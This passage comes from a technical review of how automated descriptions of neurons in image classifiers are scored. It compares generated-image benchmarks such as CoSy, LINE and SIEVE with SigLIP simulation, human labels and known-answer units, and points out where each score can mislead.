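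This works only if the generator draws a wide range of animals. "Animal" gets 0.975, the same as "dog", if the generator draws a dog every time, but below 0.5 if it draws a lion every time. The score of a broad description then depends on which examples the generator usually draws.

A small experiment by Kopf and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the image generator covers broad categories properly. They generated 50 images each for "ladybug", "pug" and increasingly broad WordNet categories, up to "entity". If the generator covers broad categories properly, the images for "entity" should differ from one another more than those for "pug". They found no relation between the breadth of the term and the similarity of the images, and suspect that a setting of the generator affects variety more than the prompt does.

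We would expect this if a generator draws only a small part of a broad category. But the experiment started from only two classes and measured how similar the images were, not how any unit responded to them, so it doesn't show how often a broad description gets an undeserved high score.

*LINE* adds a random camera angle and lighting to each prompt to make its images more diverse. For a broad description such as "animal", that would produce a dog from above and a dog at dusk, but not necessarily a flamingo. To cover the category, one could have a language model list its members, then generate images of each.

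Generated images are more clearly useful when two things usually appear together in photographs. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* describes a sparse autoencoder feature whose most activating images nearly all showed spiders on webs. Several methods labelled the feature "spider" or "garden spider". Images generated from those labels didn't activate it strongly, but images generated from "spider web" did.

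### "White areas" and other texts that are hard to draw

Some of MILAN's descriptions are as vague as "white areas", "nothing" or "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a generator has particular trouble drawing such texts, and that this probably contributed a lot to MILAN's low scores. They also argue that the descriptions are partly at fault, because people should be able to understand them.

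The argument is convincing for "nothing" and "similar patterns". A person couldn't use either to pick out the images that activate a unit, so a low score is correct whatever the generator draws. The argument is less convincing for "white areas", because people can easily point to white areas in a photograph, and a unit in an early layer could well respond to them. If SDXL generates a picture of something else from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of white areas", a correct description gets a low score. Even with perfect pictures, its score would be limited because many control photographs also contain white areas.

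MILAN also had the lowest correlation in the table of SigLIP scores for the ResNet-50, an evaluation that used no generated images. Its descriptions are therefore poor on average, and the generator isn't the only reason it came last. But that average doesn't show whether "white areas" is wrong for a particular unit. One way to find out would be to ask people, or a model such as SigLIP, whether the generated images show what the description names. If they don't, the description should get no score rather than a low one.

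Generators can also fail on whole subject areas. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* reports no generation-based scores for a network that examines skin lesions, because no suitable generator was available. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. The generated images looked very different from the real ones in perspective and texture. Of the images generated from CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 43% strongly activated the unit, compared with 57% for a network trained on places. Judging by the output units, the descriptions were also worse for the satellite network, so the generator accounts for only part of the difference.

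### MAIA: generated images during the investigation

MAIA, the AI agent that investigates units, uses generated images both to find a description and to score it. *AnyBottle* (2026) prints a shortened version of MAIA's instructions. The agent can look up the photographs that most activate a unit, generate images from text, edit existing images, and measure the unit's activation on any of them. It tests one to three prompts or edits in each experiment and then revises its hypothesis. It writes its description when it is confident, and in *AnyBottle* it has to conclude after 25 rounds.

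Editing images is also useful because it can change one thing and leave the rest alone. If the agent removes the surfboard from a picture of the sea and the activation drops, the description "sea" is too broad. Generating fifty new pictures of the sea would be a less direct test, since some might include surfboards.

Oikarinen and colleagues classify the published evaluation of MAIA's descriptions as approximately a MAD on generated images, so it has the same weakness as CoSy's MAD. Generating images from a description can show that some of them fail to activate the unit, but not what else activates it. MAIA could find that a unit responds to both dogs and cupcakes, but this kind of score would do little to reward a description that mentions the cupcakes.

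### New measures in 2026

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses a measure called Diffusion Mean Activation, or DMA:

DMA = (average activation on the generated images) / (highest activation on the probing dataset)

DMA has no control term. If a unit's activation is between 4 and 5 on every image, DMA is at least 0.8 for any description. The denominator also depends on a single image. If one unusual photograph has an activation of 20, a description whose images average 4 gets 0.2, but without that photograph it might get 0.8. To check for specificity, the paper also reports an AUC against 500 random photographs.

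On 200 ResNet50 units, labels from the paper's own method had an average DMA of 34%, compared with 31% for both CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations. On features of one sparse autoencoder, the new method averaged 57%, CLIP-Dissect 53% and Linear Explanations 54%. The new method and Linear Explanations tied with an AUC of 0.87, averaged over four networks. The new method chooses labels by what distinguishes the top images from similar images that activate the unit less, which tends to produce more specific labels. Specific labels may have an advantage on DMA because the images generated from them can concentrate on whatever activates the unit most.

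A label that is too narrow doesn't always score well. For a ResNet101 unit that responds to scenery with several trees, "cedar of Lebanon" had a DMA of 0.07, compared with 0.13 for "outdoor scene" and 0.25 for "natural forest setting". The images for "cedar of Lebanon" probably scored badly because the unit responds to a group of trees and not a single cedar. A narrow label avoids a low score only when the part of the concept it names activates the unit well.

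*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses the Activation Rate, the share of generated images that activate the unit above its top-1% cut-off on the probing dataset. This is precision, B/C, treating the generated images as the ones that fit the description. For one ResNet-18 unit, the rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards", so the check rejected the second description.

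The paper introduces its own description method, SIEVE, and reports these mean rates for the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50:

| Method | Mean Activation Rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% |
| MILAN | 46.1% |
| FALCON | 46.3% |
| WWW | 50.2% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| SIEVE | 86.3% |

Part of SIEVE's lead comes from how it selects what to score. It drops every description whose rate is below the initial mean and then recomputes the mean from the rest. For example, four descriptions with rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6. Dropping the two lowest raises the mean to 0.85, although no description has improved. Without this verification step, SIEVE's mean was 72.9%, still well above the other methods' means. SIEVE also skips units that don't respond much more to their top images than to typical ones, and without that step its mean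 was 77.9%. Skipping such units is sensible, but a comparison is fair only if all methods describe the same units.

MILAN's 46% is also hard to reconcile with its CoSy score. An image above the top-1% cut-off outranks at least 99% of the photographs, so if 46% of the generated images are above it, AUC must be at least about 0.46. Kopf and colleagues reported 0.44 for MILAN on the same layer of a ResNet50. Sampling error could explain the difference only if nearly all the other generated images ranked below nearly all the photographs. The two studies more likely used different units, prompts or versions of MILAN, so their absolute numbers probably aren't comparable.

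*LINE* uses generated images to search for a description and then uses CoSy to evaluate the result. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives earlier descriptions with their scores and proposes a new one. SDXL generates five images from it, and the neuron's average activation on these images is the description's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general description based on the three best, and LINE keeps the description with the highest score. In one example, the descriptions went from "pool table" to "weightlifting" and then to "physical exercise".

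LINE searches by average activation because AUC often saturates. Once nearly every generated image activates the unit more than nearly every photograph, a slightly better description barely changes the AUC. The average can keep rising, but it may rise because the description has narrowed to the examples that activate the unit most. The summary step proposes a broader description, which is selected only if its images activate the unit more.

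In the CoSy evaluation, LINE had the highest AUC on all six networks, averaging 0.95. On the ImageNet ResNet50 it scored 0.97, compared with 0.88 for INVERT, the next best. These results are strong evidence that LINE finds texts whose generated images activate the unit, which is also what its search optimises, but much weaker evidence that the texts cover everything the unit responds to.

### Adding recall, or labelling every image

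Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of language-model neurons by testing whether a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that fit its description. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, Huang's team measured precision on new texts generated from the description, and recall on existing texts, using a model to judge which ones fit the description. They combined precision and recall into an F1 score.

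The same procedure would work for images. For the dog unit, suppose 100 of the 500 active photographs show golden retrievers. "Golden retriever" has a precision of 1 on generated images but a recall of only 0.2 on photographs, so its F1 is 0.33. "Dog" scores 1 on precision, recall and F1. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could measure recall by rating the most activating images, as they do in most human studies.

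This procedure doesn't fix the problem with typical examples. The description "animal" has a recall of 1 for the dog unit. If one eighth of the generated animals are dogs, its precision is 0.125 and its F1 is an appropriately low 0.22, but if the generator produces only dogs, its F1 is 1. The combined score also isn't the F1 of any single dataset, because it mixes two kinds of images. Precision will be higher if the generated images activate units more than photographs do.

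The other remedy Oikarinen and colleagues suggest is to ignore the prompts and have a model estimate how well the description fits each image, generated or real. For the description "dog", a control image that shows a dog then counts as an example, and a generated image that doesn't show one no longer does. These estimates form a complete concept vector, so one can use correlation, AUPRC or IoU again.

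Adding generated images to the probing dataset still relies on simulation, so the simulator's mistakes remain. The images only add examples of concepts that are rare or absent in the dataset, and they also change how common those concepts are. Adding 50 generated accordions to 50,000 photographs that include 50 real ones doubles the share of accordions, so the scorer would have to weight the images as in the crowd study. If the photographs include no accordions, no weighting can recover the true share, and the scorer has to decide how much a response to accordions should count.

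## Units with known answers, and whether the scores agree

Nobody knows the correct description of a hidden unit, so when two scores disagree about one, researchers can't tell which score is right. They therefore also test scores and description methods on units whose correct descriptions they know.

### Where the known answers come from

The most commonly used units are those in the output layer of a classifier. Training pushes the "beagle" unit to be active on pictures of beagles and on nothing else, so "beagle" is its correct description. The concept bottleneck model and linear probes used in the extra and missing labels tests supply more units of this kind.

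A unit's known answer is right only to the extent that training taught the unit to detect its concept. Oikarinen and colleagues report a concept accuracy of 96.75% for their bottleneck model and 89.76% for their linear probes. If a concept appears in 10% of the images, a probe that always predicted that the concept was absent would be right 90% of the time. Some probes may therefore barely detect their concept, and a metric would be correct to give their official descriptions low scores.

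To test MAIA, Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons from two existing models. One locates the objects named in a text within an image, and the other outlines them. The first model's confidence serves as the neuron's activation. Some neurons respond to a single concept, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. People who compared written descriptions with the true ones preferred MAIA's to MILAN's and rated MAIA's about as good as those of human experts.

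Synthetic neurons can imitate polysemantic and context-dependent units, which output layers rarely contain. But they inherit the errors of the models they are built from. If the detector mistakes wolves for dogs, "dog" is not quite the right description of a "dog" neuron. The human judges also compared one text with another, so their judgments tested MAIA, not any score based on activations. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that most earlier work with known units also aimed to test description methods, while they aimed to test metrics.

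### Comparing a description with the class name

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units by using a text encoder to turn each description and the unit's class name into vectors, then scoring the description by the cosine similarity between them. Kopf and colleagues note that the CLIP-Dissect and INVERT papers also compared labels with the true names directly, which gives an accuracy.

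Neither comparison uses the unit's activations, which matters for synonyms and broader categories. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 50 sofas in a dataset with 1,000 pictures of furniture. The similarities below are invented but plausible.

| Description | Exact match | Text similarity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| couch | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| armchair | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| furniture | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

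"Couch" predicts the activations as well as "sofa" does but loses points because it is spelled differently. "Furniture" still gets 60% of the points, even though the unit is inactive on 95% of the images that the word fits. A method that always found a synonym would average 0.85, while one that found the exact name for half of the units and a category like "furniture" for the rest would average 0.80. The mean IoU would separate them much more clearly, at 1 for the first method and about 0.53 for the second.

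The choice of text encoder also affects the result. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, which introduced the description method SIEVE, compares several methods on the output units of a ResNet-50. With CLIP's text encoder, average scores range from 0.70 for FALCON to 0.79 for CLIP-Dissect. With MPNet, a separate text model, they range from 0.22 for FALCON to 0.45 for CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE. MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection with CLIP (0.719 against 0.707) but lower with MPNet (0.309 against 0.326). CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose its words, so its result with MPNet is more convincing than its result with CLIP.

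### Pairing every unit with every description

The second NeuronEval experiment tests the metrics on units whose correct descriptions are known. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every unit with every description in a list that included the correct one for each unit. For each metric, they ranked all the pairs together by score and used AUPRC to measure how well the ranking placed correct pairs above incorrect ones. A perfect metric gets 1, and random scores get nearly 0. In the largest setting, 1,330 test units and 1,400 descriptions make about 1.86 million pairs, of which 1,330 are correct.

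Because all units share one list, a metric gets a perfect AUPRC only if it scores every correct description above every wrong one, including those of other units. For example, a metric might give one unit's correct description 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6, and give another unit's correct description 0.5 and a wrong one 0.1. It ranks the correct description first for both units, but the first unit's wrong description outranks the second unit's correct one, so the AUPRC is 0.83. This requirement is reasonable for finding out which units have good descriptions, but stricter than necessary for choosing between two descriptions of the same unit.

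The experiment covered ten settings: four with output units of an ImageNet classifier, two with output units of a Places365 classifier, two with the sets of bird-concept units, and two with language models. The table shows the averages and three of the ImageNet settings. For "Broader categories", the experimenters added 400 categories such as "dog" to the 1,000 class names, with a unit for each.

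| Metric | Average of ten settings | Class names only | Broader categories added | Broader categories, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.703 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.751 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.699 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.643 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.693 |
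| Inverse AUC | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.544 |
| MAD | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.127 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.576 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.491 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

Almost any metric works when the candidates are only class names, since the wrong ones are descriptions such as "teapot" for a beagle unit. Adding broader categories makes recall useless. "Dog", "mammal" and "animal" all have at least as high a recall as "beagle" for that unit, so every correct pair has several wrong pairs that score at least as well. A metric would get 0.083 if each correct pair tied with about eleven wrong ones.

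MAD probably collapses for the opposite reason. A dog unit is about as active on beagles as on dogs in general, so "beagle" scores nearly as high as "dog". MAD also depends on how confident the network is in each class, so scores from different units are hard to compare in one list.

The averages therefore depend heavily on which wrong answers the experimenters included. Recall scores 0.975 and 0.995 on the two language models, where each description is a single token and none of the wrong answers is a broader category. If all ten settings had included broader categories, Recall's average would presumably be far below 0.672.

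Recall also does better with SigLIP's labels (0.576) than with human labels (0.083) once the broader categories are included. This is probably because SigLIP often fails to recognise broad categories in a picture, which lowers their recall and makes the metric look better than it is.

Correlation has the highest average, but AUPRC scores higher in all three settings where SigLIP supplied the labels for the classifiers, with correlation second each time. On Places365, AUPRC scores 0.867 and correlation 0.833. (The results table also lists the linear probes as labelled by SigLIP, and correlation scores higher there, 0.468 to 0.298, but according to the description of the experiment those labels were human.) AUPRC may be the better choice for simulation with SigLIP, at least on output units.

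The gap between metrics that pass the extra and missing labels tests and metrics that fail can be small. F1 and IoU average 0.814, while inverse balanced accuracy, which fails, averages 0.809. Oikarinen and colleagues think that metrics with a threshold lose information about the activations, and that no single threshold suits every unit. That would explain why correlation and cosine similarity score higher than F1 and IoU even though all four pass.

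### Can output units stand for hidden ones?

Oikarinen and colleagues caution that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones and that readers shouldn't rely too strongly on this experiment.

Unlike a hidden unit, an output unit always has its correct description on the list. For a hidden unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, the list might contain "dog", "animal" and "food" but no description of both. The choice for hidden units is usually between incomplete descriptions like these, and the experiment doesn't show which of them a metric would score highest.

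The shape of the activations also matters. The experimenters recorded them after the network's final function had turned them into probabilities, so a typical output unit is close to 0 on nearly every image. Cosine similarity works well on such units, but its results get much worse when a unit's average activation is well above 0. Its second place is therefore weak evidence that it would do well on hidden channels.

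Third, the experimenters tuned the thresholds on a random 5% of the known units, which isn't possible for hidden units. Correlation needs no threshold, so its advantage over F1 and IoU could be larger on hidden units than on known ones.

The problem with broad descriptions also applies to other kinds of units, because it follows from the formula for recall. Synthetic neurons that respond to two concepts, or to one concept in a certain context, would test whether some of the other findings do too. Each neuron could be paired with a description that is too narrow or too broad in a known way, to show which metrics detect the error.

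### Human labels against SigLIP

For hidden units, one can still check whether different scores rank description methods the same way. In the 2025 version of their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues say that the ranking "remained stable" between SigLIP simulation and human labels, which they take as a sign that SigLIP scoring is reliable.

The table below uses published results to compare two rankings of five methods, one based on human labels and the other on the 2025 SigLIP simulation. It counts how many of the ten pairs of methods are in opposite order in the two rankings. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about five pairs. The second row uses results from the larger 2026 study, *Beyond Top Activations*.

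| Human study | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in all eight columns of results and in both simulations, so the claim holds for first place. On the ViT-B/16, the 2025 order is identical from first to last. On the ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect is fourth of the five under simulation but second under human labels with a uniform prior. In 2026, the bottom three methods on the ViT-B/16 are in reverse order with the uniform prior.

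Most of these swaps are within the margin of error, including Describe-and-Dissect's narrow lead over CLIP-Dissect in 2025. The ranking may be stable, but the tables are too noisy to establish it below first place.

Both sides of the comparison also use SigLIP, which probably accounts for part of the agreement. Human labels and simulation disagree on 2 of 40 pairs with the SigLIP prior and 6 of 40 with the uniform prior. The methods people rated were also chosen using SigLIP's scores, so this comparison can't show whether SigLIP scores MILAN or Network Dissection too low.

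### Generated images against SigLIP

CoSy's benchmark and the SigLIP simulation both rank MILAN last, but they order the methods above it differently. The clearest evidence comes from *LINE*, which scored the same 100 units per network both ways. The table averages its results over the four ResNets, leaving out the two networks where a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect. The paper reports correlations in units of 0.1, and they are converted here to the usual scale of −1 to 1.

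| Method | CoSy AUC | CoSy MAD | Correlation with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.6 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 2.2 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.058 |

On each of the four networks, CLIP-Dissect does better than Describe-and-Dissect by both scores on generated images but worse by correlation, so the choice between the two methods depends on which kind of score is used.

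One possible reason is that Describe-and-Dissect produces broad descriptions. *LINE* gives "various perched creatures" as an example and attributes the problem to the method's use of cropped images. Many of the pictures generated from such a phrase will not activate the unit, which lowers the CoSy scores, but a correlation over real photographs can still be high because the phrase covers most of what the unit responds to. However, Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the method's descriptions are too specific, because it uses only the most activating images. They ran it with a different setup, and nobody seems to have measured how broad the descriptions are in either setup.

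Even two scores called "correlation with SigLIP" can disagree as much as two different metrics. *LINE* ranked these two methods in the opposite order from the 2025 simulation on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Describe-and-Dissect's lead there, 0.066 to 0.033, is about five standard errors, so the choice of units is unlikely to explain it.

Neither CoSy's benchmark nor *LINE*'s comparison included Linear Explanations. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* did include it, on 200 ResNet50 units, but it only tied with CLIP-Dissect by average activation on generated images, without the lead it has under correlation.

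### Descriptions chosen by the score itself

A method can raise its score without describing a unit better by using broad or narrow wording, or by choosing the description with the same score later used to evaluate it.

Scoring on new images removes the points that a description gained by chance during the search, but not those that come from the scorer's errors. If SigLIP scores certain rocks as coral, it will do so in the new images too, and "coral reef" will keep its undeserved points.

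Each method optimizes a particular measure, which Kopf and colleagues list as IoU for Network Dissection, AUC for INVERT, and variants of WPMI for MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. They warn that INVERT's AUC scores in their own benchmark, CoSy, may therefore be too high. INVERT did lead CLIP-Dissect on more networks by AUC than by MAD. But the advantage from optimizing AUC is small, because INVERT searches with labelled photographs and CoSy scores with generated images. In *LINE*'s rerun, INVERT had a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect on only two of six networks.

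Linear Explanations shares two things with the score that ranks it first, the metric (correlation) and, in its best version, the concept source (SigLIP). The single-concept results of the 2025 simulation make it possible to separate them, because one version of Linear Explanations learns from human class labels, as INVERT does. On the ResNet-50, that version scored 0.179 and INVERT 0.187, so aiming at correlation instead of AUC brought no advantage. Switching to SigLIP's labels raised the score to 0.241. On the ViT-B/16, the human-label version already scored twice as high as INVERT, and SigLIP's labels added only a little. The shared concept source thus seems to matter more on one network and the metric on the other. (The two methods differ in other ways as well, so this is only a rough separation.)

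The human study removes some of this advantage, because people supply the labels, but the shared metric remains.

LINE's search matches the scoring more closely than any other method's does, because LINE searches with images from SDXL, the generator CoSy also uses. Replacing SDXL with another generator, FLUX, in the search but not in the scoring lowered LINE's CoSy scores, though they stayed above those of the other methods. The correlation with SigLIP hardly changed. Part of LINE's lead therefore comes from sharing a generator. Changing the generator can't remove LINE's other advantage, which is that LINE and CoSy both reward descriptions whose pictures activate the unit, even when the descriptions are too narrow.

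SIEVE shows how large the effect can be. It discards descriptions with a low Activation Rate on generated images, and on that measure it scores 86% to CLIP-Dissect's 58% on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. On the output units, scored by text similarity to the class name, the two methods get almost the same results, at 0.791 and 0.787 with CLIP and 0.455 and 0.446 with MPNet. The comparison isn't exact because the two tests use different layers, but a method that described units so much better should probably have a larger lead on units with known names.

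MILAN may be the earliest case of scores disagreeing. It did best on BERTScore, which compared its descriptions with human annotations like those it was trained on, but it did poorly on most later scores.

These overlaps weaken the claims that LINE and SIEVE are best on generated images, that INVERT is better than CLIP-Dissect by AUC, and that Linear Explanations is best by correlation with SigLIP. Comparisons are safer when the winning method was not designed around the score. Two examples are CLIP-Dissect's lead over Describe-and-Dissect on generated images and LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect by correlation with SigLIP. In the first, Describe-and-Dissect uses generated images to choose among its own candidate descriptions, so any advantage from the overlap would have favored it over CLIP-Dissect.

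### What an independent check would need

For an independent check, the concept labels should come from people, or from a model that no method used to write its descriptions. The images should come from a collection that was not used in the search, and all methods should describe the same units, including the difficult ones. Using at least two metrics that pass the extra and missing labels tests would be better than using one, because a method could be tuned to a single score.

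Much of this is affordable. At the 2026 crowd study's price of about $2.16 per description, people could label images for six methods on 100 units for roughly $1,300. Choosing the images by activation alone would keep SigLIP out of the process, but it would take more ratings to reach the same accuracy.

Editing images provides another kind of evidence and requires neither labels for a whole dataset nor a similarity model. *LINE* includes a small test in which an image model removes the described object from a photograph and leaves the rest of the scene. When the model removed a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, the activations of the units with those descriptions fell close to zero. This shows that the activations depended on the named objects in those pictures, but not that the descriptions cover everything the units respond to. The editing model also sometimes leaves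 the object in place or introduces flaws, so a failed test is hard to interpret.
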